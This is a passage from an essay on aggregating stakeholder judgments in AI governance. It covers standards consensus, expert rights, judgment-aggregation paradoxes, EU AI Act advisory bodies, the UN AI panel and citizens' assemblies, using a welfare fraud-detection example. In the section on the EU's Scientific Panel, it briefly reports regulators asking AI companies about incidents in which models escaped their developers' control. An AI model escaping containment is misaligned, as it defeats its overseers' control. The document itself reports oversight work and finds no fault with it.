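Because abstentions do not count, this arrangement can hide opposition. Suppose claimants' organisations in ten countries firmly oppose a draft. In five countries their opposition prevents a national consensus, so the national bodies abstain. In the other five, the national bodies decide that the balance of opinion favours the draft and vote yes. Every vote counted is then in favour, although claimants' organisations objected in all ten countries.

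### Why consensus needs no common scale

The welfare committee would have to put a number on the claimants' competence relative to the researchers' if it weighted the groups. If it seeks consensus instead, it only has to ask each group whether it can accept the draft. Each group uses its own knowledge and its own idea of what matters to compare the draft with what would happen without it, so nobody has to measure the claimants' relief against the vendors' costs.

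If every group considers the draft at least as good as no draft, and at least one group considers it better, adopting it is what economists call a Pareto improvement. As with the two drafts in Rabinowicz's example, this reasoning suits preferences better than judgments, because a factual claim can be false even if no group objects to it.

Suppose the welfare systems now in use wrongly flag 8% of honest claimants, and the committee is choosing a limit on that rate for its test. Researchers think nobody can reliably verify a limit below 1%. Claimants will accept any limit up to 2% and regulators any limit up to 3%, while vendors say they can't meet anything below 1.5%. The committee can therefore find a range that no group opposes, 1.5% to 2%, without scoring anybody. But it can't use consensus to choose a limit within that range. In the earlier example with 9,700 honest claimants, a 2% limit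 would allow about 48 more people to be wrongly flagged than a 1.5% limit.

The groups can also agree on the test without agreeing on the reasons. Researchers may support it because they accept that systems passing it wrongly flag fewer than 2% of honest claimants. Claimants may doubt that this error rate is low enough to prevent serious harm to honest claimants, and still prefer the test to having none. The committee can adopt the test, but it can't report that its members believe honest claimants suffer no serious harm.

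The leaders still have to compare groups to some extent when they decide whether an objector is an "important part" of an interest. If one small claimants' association keeps objecting, they must judge how important it is, which is no easier to check than how competent it is. This is why *For a 'Standardisation Governance Act'* (2024), a paper by the European consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC, calls for groups like theirs to have the right to chair technical committees.

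### Delay, vague text and the status quo

Building consensus is slow. An international standard must circulate as a committee draft for at least eight weeks, then go through a twelve-week first vote of national bodies and a final vote that usually lasts six weeks. These steps take half a year even if nobody asks for a second draft. The first deadline for European standards for the AI Act was April 2025, and the second was August 2026. In September 2025, the joint committee expected to deliver its first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, according to its presentation in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The committee attributed the delay partly to the time needed to build consensus, but also to the technical complexity of the work and the number of experts new to drafting standards.

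Parties can agree more quickly on vague wording. If claimants insist on 2% and vendors on 4%, both may accept a text requiring that a system wrongly flag "no more honest claimants than is proportionate". Whoever applies the standard, initially the vendor, then decides what is proportionate. In Europe, the Commission's check on clarity makes vague wording harder to use. When it reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025, one of its main concerns was how detailed their technical requirements were.

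Legislators can create the same problem earlier by leaving terms undefined. The European Union (2012) stated in its standardisation regulation that legal requirements should be precise enough that standards bodies do not misinterpret them. ANEC and BEUC objected that the proposed AI Act required checks for "possible biases" without defining bias. They want to bar harmonised standards from defining ethical values or interpreting fundamental rights. Under their proposal, a standards committee could decide how to measure wrong flags but not how much harm to claimants is acceptable.

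The advantage for whoever prefers the status quo is harder to remove, because it comes from what happens if talks fail. Suppose the vendors are happy to have no test. Without one, the systems will go on wrongly flagging 8% of honest claimants, or 776 people out of 9,700. The vendors can refuse any limit below 7%, which allows 679 wrong flags, and the claimants are still better off accepting 7% than having no test, so they can't get the 2% limit. Giving the claimants more seats wouldn't help them if the vendors still counted as an important interest.

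European rules add to this advantage. Once work on a standard begins, CEN-CENELEC members may not publish new national standards that could prejudice it, unless an exception applies, so a national body that wanted a strict welfare test could have to wait for the others. However, the AI Act makes stalling less attractive by allowing the European Commission to write its own "common specifications" if the standards prove inadequate. In its reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in September 2025, the Commission said it had no plans to write them at that stage, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

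### Vetoes for stakeholder groups

*The Last Vote*, the 2025 scheme for governing language models, goes further than standards bodies. Sahoo and Chhawacharia think current governance favours technical expertise and consults everyone else only symbolically, which weakens its legitimacy. They name seven categories of expertise and give a reason for including each. Technical practitioners know what is feasible, and academic researchers can study safety without immediate commercial pressure. Democratic representatives have electoral legitimacy, and civil society organisations speak for the public interest. Industry knows markets and costs, affected communities have experienced harms that audits and simulations miss, and international partners can coordinate across borders.

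The powers of these groups grow with the risk. Low-risk uses of AI call for public comments and hearings, and medium-risk uses for citizen panels and workshops. For high-risk uses, the groups share formal authority over the decision, including veto rights. The best argument for sharing authority this way is that a group with a veto can't be included only for show.

Vetoes, however, block protective rules as readily as harmful ones. If seven groups each have an independent 90% chance of accepting a proposal, all seven accept it only 48% of the time, whether the proposal is a dangerous system or a safeguard against one. Giving claimants a veto over the city's use of a fraud-detection system protects them, but giving vendors a veto over the welfare test lets them protect themselves by preventing the test. Sahoo and Chhawacharia list among their open problems that consensus-building may entrench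 the status quo and block structural reforms.

Their appendix describes a milder power than the word "veto" suggests. Affected communities can petition for an independent review, which forces the committee to reconsider. The organisation deploying the system must then show that it has reduced the risk. The ISO/IEC rules similarly give sustained opponents a right to a hearing, but the appendix moves the burden of proof to the deployer.

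If the groups still can't agree after further deliberation, the decision defaults to the most protective assessment from the communities directly affected. This reverses the bargaining in the welfare example, because the claimants lose nothing by refusing a 7% limit and the vendors have to make a better offer. The default favours one group, and the scheme's appendix also gives the groups numerical weights based partly on expertise and on how severely AI affects them. Both features depart from the idea that nobody needs to rank the groups.

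It is also not always easy to identify the most protective assessment. When Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, as its Participation Council had urged, welfare decisions stayed with caseworkers, who had their own biases.

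## Giving each group the questions it knows best

Seeking consensus gives every group a say on the whole draft, including the parts it knows little about. People who hold the dividing view would instead give each premise to the group most competent to judge it. On the welfare committee, researchers would settle T (systems passing the test wrongly flag fewer than 2% of honest claimants) and claimants would settle R (if T is true, honest claimants suffer no serious harm). The committee would then derive its judgment on S (honest claimants suffer no serious harm) from their answers.

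In social choice theory, an expert right is a rule that gives one group the final word on a claim. To assign these rights, the committee has to know which group is better on each question, but it doesn't have to compare the groups overall.

### What dividing gains

Suppose again that researchers are right 90% of the time about T and 60% about R, and claimants the reverse. If errors on different premises are independent, a committee that follows one group throughout gets both premises right 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.6). A committee that follows researchers on T and claimants on R gets both right 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). The gap widens with a third premise, such as the claim that the law lets the city use risk scores. If regulators are right about that premise 90% of the time and everyone else 60%, a committee that follows one group throughout gets all three right 32% of the time, while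 one that follows the best group on each premise does so 73% of the time.

The committee can sometimes assign the questions wrongly and still do better than if it followed one group throughout. If it gives T to the claimants and R to the researchers, it gets both premises right only 36% of the time. But if it tossed a coin to choose between this assignment and the right one, it would average 58.5%.

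A committee that mainly fears approving a harmful test should look instead at how often it would accept S when T is true and R is false, meaning that the test works as advertised but seriously hurts people. Under expert rights, the committee makes this mistake 9% of the time, when the researchers get T right and the claimants get R wrong. If it followed the claimants on both premises, it would do so only 6% of the time, because they would often reject T by mistake. But when both premises are true, following the claimants alone would lead it to accept S 54% of the time, compared with 81% under expert rights.

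Members may also get better at a question by specialising in it. List compares a committee of twenty people, each right 60% of the time, with two halves of ten who each study one premise and so become right 70% of the time. A majority of the twenty is right about a given premise 75.5% of the time, and a majority of ten specialists 85% of the time. In a committee of fifty whose members are right 60% of the time, specialising only has to raise that figure to about 64% for splitting into halves to make the committee more accurate.

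Dividing the premises among groups ignores what the other groups know about each one. In the earlier example where Bram and Chris could outvote the more accurate Anna, giving Anna an expert right would have lowered the committee's accuracy from 82.6% to 80%. Expert rights therefore make most sense when one group knows far more about a premise than the others do.

### When majorities contradict themselves

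A committee could also split the decision into premises and let everyone vote on all of them. Suppose it has three members with these views:

| | T | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | True | True | True |
| Member 2 | True | False | False |
| Member 3 | False | True | False |
| Majority | True | True | False |

In this example of the discursive dilemma, each member's judgments are consistent, but the majority inconsistently accepts T and R while rejecting S.

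The committee can avoid this inconsistency in two ways. Under premise-based voting, members vote on T and R and derive S from the results, so this committee accepts S. Under conclusion-based voting, they vote only on S, and this committee rejects it. Because the committee then has no collective view of T or R, it can't say which premise failed.

The French Constituent Assembly faced a choice of this kind in 1789 when it was deciding whether to have a second chamber of parliament, according to an account by the political theorist Jon Elster that List retells. Reactionaries wanted to destabilise the regime and opposed a second chamber because they thought it would bring stability. Moderates wanted stability and supported the chamber for the same reason. Radicals also wanted stability, but thought a second chamber would undermine it. A majority therefore thought stability was desirable, and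 a different majority thought a second chamber would produce it. The Assembly voted only on the conclusion and rejected the second chamber.

Which procedure is more accurate depends on which mistake matters more. Take a committee of eleven, each right 65% of the time about each premise, whose members reject S whenever they reject T or R. If both premises are true, premise-based voting accepts S 72% of the time and conclusion-based voting only 30%, because an individual member accepts both premises just 42% of the time. If T is true and R is false, premise-based voting wrongly accepts S about 13% of the time and conclusion-based voting about 2%. List shows that when both premises are true, premise-based voting becomes almost certain to accept S as the committee grows, and conclusion-based voting almost certain to reject it.

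Majority voting is not the only rule with this problem. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no aggregation rule can meet all of the following conditions when the claims are connected as T, R and S are:

- The rule works for every combination of complete and consistent individual judgments.
- It counts members equally, so it makes no difference who holds which judgment.
- It treats all claims alike. The collective judgment on a claim depends only on members' judgments about that claim, and in the same way for every claim.
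- It always produces a complete and consistent set of collective judgments, including whatever follows from them.

The three members in the table show why. Two of them accept T, two accept R and two reject S. A committee that counts members equally and treats claims alike must therefore adopt all three majority judgments or reverse all three. Adopting them produces the contradiction in the table. Reversing them means denying T, denying R and accepting S. But on the simplest reading of R, denying it means saying that T is true and honest claimants still suffer serious harm, which contradicts both denying T and accepting S.

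Counting members unequally doesn't help much by itself. List and the economist Franz Dietrich later proved a stronger theorem that doesn't require members to count equally. The only rules that satisfy its conditions make the committee adopt one fixed person's judgments on everything, or their exact opposite.

A committee therefore has to give up one of the other conditions. It can hope that members' views line up along a single dimension, such as left to right, with those who accept a given claim on one side and those who reject it on the other. Majority judgments are then consistent, and List thinks discussion may bring views closer to this pattern. Or the committee can require more than two-thirds support for any judgment. That rules out the contradiction over T, R and S, but often leaves the committee with no judgment, just as standards bodies sometimes fail to reach consensus.

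The third possibility is to treat some claims differently from others. Premise-based voting does this, and so do expert rights, which also give members unequal weight.

### A conclusion that everyone rejects

Expert rights prevent majorities from contradicting themselves, because the committee derives S and never votes on it. But they can also force a committee to accept a conclusion that all its members reject, as Dietrich and List (2007), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, proved. Their own example concerns carbon emissions and global warming, and it has the same structure as the welfare case:

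| | T | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | True | False | False |
| Claimants | False | True | False |
| Committee, using expert rights | True | True | True |

The researchers think the test keeps wrong flags below 2% but that honest claimants will still suffer serious harm. The claimants think a rate below 2% would prevent serious harm, but they don't believe the test achieves it. If the regulators and vendors each share one of these positions, everyone on the committee believes that honest claimants suffer serious harm. But the committee accepts the researchers' judgment that the test keeps wrong flags below 2% (T) and the claimants' judgment that this rate would prevent serious harm (R), so it has to report that no honest claimant suffers serious harm.

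Dietrich and List's theorem covers any rule that produces consistent collective judgments. They show that such a rule can't combine three features:

- It works for every combination of complete and consistent individual judgments.
- At least two people each have the final word on at least one claim.
- The committee accepts any claim that all its members accept.

The theorem applies if and only if the claims under discussion are connected, meaning that for any two of them, or their denials, some set of further claims is compatible with either one but not with both. T and R meet this test because the denial of S is compatible with each alone but not with both. The proof generalises the table. One expert accepts the first claim and another accepts the second, and both accept the further claims. The experts' rights commit the committee to the first two claims, and unanimity commits it to the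 rest, so its judgments are inconsistent.

The result also holds for groups, even when their rights are so weak that a group settles a claim only if all its members agree on it. The theorem applies whatever the reason for the right. Some people would give claimants the final word on R because they bear the harm, whether or not they know more about it. Dietrich and List call this a liberal right, after a paradox about individual liberty that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970.

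For factual claims, the choice between expert rights and unanimity should depend on which is more likely to lead to the truth. Dietrich and List leave that open because it depends on how competent the members are and whether their judgments are independent.

Suppose that before hearing from anyone, the welfare committee thinks each premise is as likely to be true as false. On the competence figures used above, the researchers' acceptance of T multiplies the odds in its favour by nine, and the claimants' rejection divides them by 1.5. This leaves odds of six to one for T, and the odds for R are the same. The chance that both premises are true is therefore 36 in 49, or 73%, so the committee should accept S although every member rejects it. The unanimous rejection adds no information here, because each group worked out its view of S from its judgments on T and R. Each group was probably wrong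 about the premise it knows less well.

This changes if the groups also have direct evidence about S, for example because claimants have seen what happens to their neighbours. Suppose each group's direct evidence is right three-quarters of the time, both groups' evidence counts against S, and S is false whenever either premise is. Together, the two pieces of evidence divide the odds of S by nine, lowering the chance that S is true to 24%. A committee that uses expert rights should therefore ask its members how they reached their view of the conclusion before overruling them.

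### Avoiding the clash

The clash can't occur if the groups' questions are unconnected. The World Health Organization's separate panels on lead and hepatitis A could not contradict each other in this way, because no third claim depended on both answers. Dietrich and List think unconnected questions are rare in collective decisions. The welfare committee can't avoid the clash this way, because its decision depends on both T and R.

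Members can also abstain outside their field. Only one member needs to do this, provided their judgments are compatible with anything the others might decide within their own fields. A researcher who accepts T and abstains on R must also abstain on S, because she would in effect reject R, which is the claimants' question, if she accepted T and rejected S. If she abstains on S, the group no longer rejects it unanimously.

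Abstention works only if the experts' decisions can't directly contradict each other. On the simplest reading of R, rejecting R implies that T is true, so claimants who reject R would contradict researchers who reject T. The committee should therefore read R as a prediction about what would happen if the error rate were below 2%. Claimants can make that prediction whether or not the test achieves that rate.

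The problem also disappears if at least one member always defers to the researchers on T and the claimants on R. A regulator who did this in the example would have to accept T and R, and therefore S, so the committee would no longer reject S unanimously. Because her judgments are consistent and include everything the experts decided, no unanimous judgment can conflict with those decisions.

A committee can't count on having such a member, so Dietrich and List suggest that it may need a rule for which principle to set aside. One option is to make expert rights conditional, so that a group loses the final word on a claim when its answer would lead to a conclusion that everyone rejects. This rule would be simple to write, but it would give the wrong answer in the first of the two calculations above.

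Expert rights also give their holders a reason to be dishonest. In the example, the claimants accept R, but they think S is false and probably don't want the committee to announce it. If they falsely reject R, the committee no longer has grounds for S. The researchers can also block S by rejecting T. List makes a similar point about the French Assembly, where reactionaries and radicals could each have blocked the second chamber by misstating one premise. He adds that whoever chooses the premises can influence the outcome. In the example, someone has to decide that the welfare question depends on T and R and not, for example, on how much money the city would save.

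### Renn's three steps

In a 1993 paper, *Public Participation in Decision Making*, the sociologist Ortwin Renn and colleagues described a way to divide the work. Stakeholder groups first say what matters to them, and the organisers combine their concerns into a list of criteria. Experts then rate how well each option does on each criterion. Finally, citizens chosen by lot use those ratings to evaluate the options, with experts and stakeholders available to answer questions.

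Renn's division differs from the one between T and R. Stakeholders contribute concerns, experts contribute estimates, and neither group decides how much each criterion matters. The procedure therefore relies on separating questions of fact from questions of value, a separation that critics dispute.

In the welfare case, the stakeholders might name three criteria: protecting honest claimants, catching fraud and keeping costs down. Experts might then rate a strict test and a lax test out of ten on each criterion.

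| Criterion | Strict test | Lax test |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting honest claimants | 9 | 5 |
| Catching fraud | 4 | 8 |
| Keeping costs down | 3 | 7 |

With the same expert ratings, the citizens' weights determine which test scores higher. If they weight the three criteria equally, the lax test scores 6.7 and the strict test 5.3. If they give protection 60% of the weight and the other two criteria 20% each, the strict test scores 6.8 and the lax test 6.0.

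West Germany tried this approach in the early 1980s, before Renn and his colleagues published the general procedure. The federal research ministry wanted to know which energy policy citizens would prefer, and a parliamentary commission had drawn up four paths with different amounts of nuclear power and energy saving. Researchers interviewed political, industrial and social organisations about their aims and arranged these into a common set of criteria, including cost, security of supply, health and the environment. Experts assessed the four paths, and then several hundred citizens, chosen by lot in several cities, judged them and leaned towards saving energy.

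Under this arrangement, the citizens combine the separate answers, but only as advisers. The ministry was free to ignore them, and a city that used the procedure to choose a welfare test would be too.

### The EU AI Act's advisory bodies

The EU has divided the job of advising the European Commission on its AI Act among three bodies. The AI Board is made up of representatives of the member states, the Scientific Panel consists of independent experts, and the Advisory Forum brings together industry, civil society and academia. The Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks.

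According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Commission appointed the members of the scientific panel in June 2026 in their personal capacity. They help the Commission enforce the rules on general-purpose AI and can alert it to large-scale risks. In the autumn they contributed questions that the AI Office put to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which AI models had escaped their developers' control. The Office asked about every containment breach, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result.

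That inquiry divided the work sensibly. The researchers knew what to ask, the companies knew what had happened, and the Office had the power to demand answers. But this arrangement depends on the companies to report the facts about their own conduct.

The Advisory Forum first met in June 2026. At its second meeting, on 16 November, members elected two co-chairs to two-year terms and adopted rules of procedure, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, which works on fundamental rights, represents the non-commercial members. Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells predictive analytics software, represents the commercial members.

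The Forum's two co-chairs reflect its opposing interests, but vendors and civil society organisations discuss the same topics together. The Forum is therefore closer to balancing the groups' interests than to dividing questions among them. People who claim benefits have no co-chair of their own, and would have to make their case through organisations on the non-commercial side.

The AI Board also endorsed new rules at its meeting on 18 November, under which it will have an elected chair serving two years (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Irish government, which held the rotating presidency of the EU Council, chaired the meeting. The leaders of the Scientific Panel and the Forum came to discuss how the three bodies could work together.

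The Commission combines the three bodies' advice, and the Act contains no formula for doing so when they disagree. The Commission also strongly influences which questions they consider. At the Forum's November meeting, the AI Office presented the subjects on which it might want advice, and members discussed either AI companions or AI agents. The Scientific Panel's members could propose their own topics to discuss with the Office. As List's point about choosing premises implies, an office that chooses the questions and combines the answers has considerable power, even if every adviser answers honestly.

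The division also leaves gaps. The Scientific Panel mainly deals with general-purpose AI, so it is not the obvious body to assess T, a claim about the error rates of specialised welfare systems. None of the three bodies has special responsibility for R either.

### The UN's panel and the Oxford proposal

The United Nations has separated scientific assessment from political discussion, but has included several groups on the scientific side. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel writes an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The same resolution created the Global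 Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other stakeholders at which the panel presents its report.

The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, they come from academia, the private sector, civil society and the technical community. They elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs in March.

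The panel brings in different kinds of knowledge by choosing members with different backgrounds. This is roughly what United Nations University (2025) recommends for such scientific panels, which it thinks should draw on social science, local knowledge and private-sector insight without creating conflicts of interest. Those conflicts are hard to avoid with a single body. Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, notes that four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

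Before the General Assembly settled on this design, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, had proposed a structure that separated the groups more strictly. They were writing for an AI governance programme at the University of Oxford. Under their proposal:

- An expert committee of 15 to 20 people with no direct ties to industry or government would write the annual report.
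- Four working groups would supply it with evidence, and each could include up to three specialists with ties to industry or civil society.
- An industry council and a civil society council would each meet the experts at least three times a year and comment on drafts.
- A council of 40 member states would approve the choice of experts and the final report.

One reason Morse and her colleagues give for the separate councils is that each group knows different things. Industry has the best information about what AI can do and may share it more readily at regular meetings, while civil society organisations monitor AI's effects on marginalised people. As in the EU, the affected people would have no body of their own.

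The proposal is unusually clear about who combines the answers. The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the states voted to amend it. If all 40 states voted, an amendment would need 27 votes, so 14 states could block it. Those 14 could also block the whole report, because approving it requires the same majority.

Any state could add a footnote recording its dissent, but the industry and civil society councils could each add one only if all their members agreed. A single company or civil society organisation could therefore stop the rest of its council from putting an objection on record.

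The members of the UN's AI panel combine their own judgments. No body of states approves the text, and the United Nations says it does not review or approve the panel's findings. The General Assembly left the panel to set its own procedures. When the Assembly appointed the members, one speaker urged them to agree on rules for handling differences of opinion and to publish those rules, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, a report from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC).

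In its preliminary report, published in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says the text represents a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel doesn't explain how it decides what to write when members disagree, or how much agreement it counts as consensus. Dignum sat on the earlier UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Unless the panel explains how it handles disagreement, a reader can't tell whether a finding about, say, wrongful fraud accusations came from the members who study them or from a compromise among all 40.

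The Global Dialogue also combines the panel's findings with the views of governments and stakeholders. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write the summary. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, must also consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that the co-chairs use the panel's work to guide those consultations. The resolution asks them to take account of earlier Dialogue summaries and stakeholders' contributions, but gives no rule for weighing these against the panel's findings.

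## Letting randomly chosen citizens hear every group and judge

Once each group has answered its own questions, somebody has to weigh the answers, and neither the EU nor the UN has a rule for doing so. Supporters of the citizen judgment view would give this job to randomly chosen members of the public, much as a criminal trial lets police officers, forensic scientists and the accused testify but keeps them off the jury. In the welfare case, the city would draw perhaps forty residents at random and have them hear researchers, claimants, regulators and vendors before judging whether to adopt the test.

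The AI & Democracy Foundation, which promotes panels of randomly chosen citizens, argues in its *Frequently asked questions* that panel members have no donors to please and no election to win. It says that if they also get time, pay and balanced information, they can reach a considered judgment instead of reporting a first reaction. It adds that because the panel resembles the population that will live under the rule, it can act as a "democratic adjudicator" among the stakeholders.

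Panel members still have to decide whether to believe the researcher or the vendor, but they decide claim by claim after questioning both, so nobody has to give either group an overall score. The citizens in Renn's procedure start from ratings that experts have already made, whereas panel members also judge the testimony behind the ratings. If researchers and claimants both thought that honest claimants would suffer serious harm, but for incompatible reasons, a panel could ask each group how it had reached that view, which a fixed rule can't do. The drawback of this freedom is that two panels could hear the same witnesses and reach different verdicts.

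### A Danish consensus conference, step by step

The best-known procedure is the consensus conference, which the Danish Board of Technology, an agency that advised Denmark's parliament, developed in the late 1980s. It is a form of participatory technology assessment, in which lay people or stakeholders join experts in an organised study of a technology's consequences. *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (Sclove, 2010) describes how it works.

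The Board first picks a topic broader than the toxicity of one chemical but narrower than a national environmental strategy. It appoints a steering committee with members from opposing sides, such as an academic scientist, an industry researcher, a trade unionist and someone from a public interest group.

The Board then looks for lay volunteers, either through newspaper advertisements or by writing to a random sample of 2,000 people. Applicants send a one-page letter about themselves and why they want to take part. Usually 100 to 200 people reply, and from these the Board selects a panel of about 15 that roughly mirrors the population in age, occupation and so on. It leaves out anyone with significant knowledge of the topic or a particular interest in it. The Danish panel is not chosen purely by lottery, because its members have all volunteered and the Board has chosen among them.

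The panel meets for two preparatory weekends. At the first, members discuss a background paper that the steering committee has screened and start to write their questions. The Board uses those questions to look for witnesses, who include scientists, ethicists and representatives of unions, companies and environmental groups. At the second weekend, the panel reads more and refines its questions. The Board then finalizes the list of witnesses and asks them to prepare short answers in plain language.

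The conference lasts four days and is held in the parliament building, where the public can attend. On the first day each expert speaks for 20 to 30 minutes and takes questions. On the second, the panel cross-examines the experts on gaps and disagreements, and the experts then leave. The panel spends the rest of that day and all of the third writing its report, with secretarial help but full control of the content. The report sets out what the members agree on and where they still differ. On the last day the experts may correct only factual errors, and the panel presents the report at a press conference.

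The lay members seek consensus among themselves. Unlike in a standards committee, no vendor or regulator has to accept the result. The report is only advisory.

### How a panel examined the economists

The Board's conference of May 2003 was about environmental economics, which puts prices on damage to nature so that governments can compare the damage with the cost of preventing it. The Danish government had recently begun to rely on environmental economists. For *Experts on public trial*, Blok (2007) watched the public sessions, analysed the documents and interviewed the Board's project coordinator. He had no access to the panel's private discussions, so he used the wording of its report to infer which witnesses had persuaded it.

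The citizens chose their witnesses from a list that a planning committee of professionals had drawn up. Nineteen experts testified, nine of them economists. The others included natural scientists, political scientists, an environmental sociologist and a representative of a nature conservation group. None of Denmark's several ecological economists, who belong to a rival school, testified.

The sharpest exchange concerned the discount rate, the percentage by which economists mark down future costs and benefits per year. At 3%, €1 million of damage fifty years from now counts as about €228,000 today. At 6%, it counts as about €54,000, so the choice of rate can decide whether preventing the damage looks worthwhile. The sociologist proposed a rate of zero. That would have dismantled the economists' method, so they had to respond, and their replies showed the panel how much they disagreed with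 one another.

In their defense, one economist argued that a number is better than no number, and several blamed the uncertainty in their results on gaps in natural science. The coordinator told Blok that the citizens lost some respect for the economists because the economists seemed unable to listen to the panel's concerns. Some of the economists complained afterwards that the citizens would not listen.

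The panel called the method a useful practical tool, provided that analysts publicly state major uncertainties, other disciplines help design and check the studies, and politicians do not leave ethical questions to economists. The Board expected environmental economics to gain influence whatever the panel said, so before anyone testified it had decided to ask about the method's strengths and weaknesses rather than whether the government should use it at all. Blok thinks this probably explains much of the panel's "yes, but" answer.

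### Citizens' assemblies on AI

Since 2023, organisers in several countries have asked panels of this kind to consider AI. During that year's AI summit in Britain, members of a People's Panel on AI spent four days in London questioning expert witnesses and attending public events. They made seven recommendations in a closing "verdict" session, according to Connected by Data (2024). In Belgium, 60 people chosen by lot wrote a text on AI and approved it in April 2024. According to the version Missions Publiques published, every member could comment on the text, and the panel either worked each comment in or put it in an annex.

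In Ireland, a jury of 24 met from September to December 2024 to consider AI in healthcare. It made 25 recommendations, including strong legislation, and held that AI should always work alongside humans, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). IPPOSI, a platform for patient organisations, scientists and industry, organised the jury, so it was run by groups with an interest in the subject.

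The organisers of two later assemblies published more about how they chose members:

| | French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | North Rhine-Westphalia, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 7,000 | 5,000 |
| People who volunteered | 177 | 376 |
| Members | 40 | 78 |
| Days of meetings | 4 | 8 |
| Question | Members chose the issues | Set in advance |

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) documents the Swiss assembly, which took place at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The Federal Statistical Office supplied the 7,000 addresses. Only 177 people, 2.5% of those invited, were willing and able to give up two weekends, and they were not typical. Of these volunteers, 49% had a degree and 7% placed themselves on the right, compared with 44% and 11% of the 734 people who answered the accompanying survey.

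The organisers corrected for this with a lottery that weighted each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the group close to targets for age, sex, education and political position. In the final group 37.5% had a degree and 8% were on the right, so the lottery overcorrected the education bias but only slightly reduced the political one. It could not correct for traits the organisers did not measure, such as an unusual interest in AI.

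On the first weekend, the members heard talks, questioned two members of parliament and grouped their concerns into eight clusters. On the second weekend, they narrowed these to five issues and wrote proposals for each in small groups. They then settled the final wording together on a large screen, voting where they disagreed. The 20 proposals include a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a label for works made by humans, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

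The organisers had their own interests. The main expert, Marcel Salathé, came from the EPFL AI Center, which ran the event and helped pay for it. One proposal was for lasting research funding, with EPFL named as a possible recipient. On average, members left with a more favourable view of AI. In the exit survey they rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which suggests that they did not feel steered, but other speakers might have left them with different opinions.

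The state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, commissioned the assembly there. nexus Institut, which organised it, planned meetings in Düsseldorf and video conferences, with presentations by experts and stakeholders. Members had to say how digital progress and AI could help people live self-determined lives into old age, even when they are ill or need care. Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* (2026) lists their proposals: a chatbot that answers questions about long-term care and forwards applications to the right agency, minimum standards for care apps, and widespread use of robots to relieve nursing-home staff. They insisted that the chatbot should supplement, not replace, local contacts such as neighbourhood nurses. The question did not cover whether AI should have a role, so like the Danish panel in 2003 they worked within a frame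 that others had set. The parliament is to debate the recommendations, which do not bind it.

A panel's size affects whether it includes anyone from a small group. If 5% of residents claim welfare, a simple random draw of 15 people has a 46% chance of including no claimant. The chance falls to 13% with 40 members and 2% with 78. A single claimant among 78 can tell the others what a stopped payment is like but can't outvote them. A city that wants to learn from an affected community therefore has to call people from it as witnesses as well as relying on the lottery.

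More assemblies may follow. In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended one on AI and digitalisation (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A group of stakeholders convened by the University of Edinburgh wants a permanent one for the United Kingdom (*Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*).

Supporters disagree somewhat about which questions suit an assembly. Pop Stefanija and Heyman, in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, stress trade-offs between values. The forum post *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) adds setting limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency and reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, propose a more ambitious role in *Let The People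 Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They argue that AI companies and governments would each slow down if they could trust their rivals to do the same. Evaluators engaged by the companies cannot provide that trust by themselves, so Landemore and Tang want a global citizens' assembly that is independent of both companies and governments.

### Collecting judgments online

An assembly of 78 people costs a lot per person and leaves out everyone else. Online consultations cost less per person and can include many more people. A French one on AI, which closed in October 2025, drew 33,922 participants, 1,025 proposals and 102,236 votes, according to the platform Make.org's *Comment l’IA peut-elle améliorer la vie des Français en limitant les risques ?* (2025). That is about three votes per participant and a hundred per proposal. Participants choose themselves and don't have to hear witnesses before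 voting.

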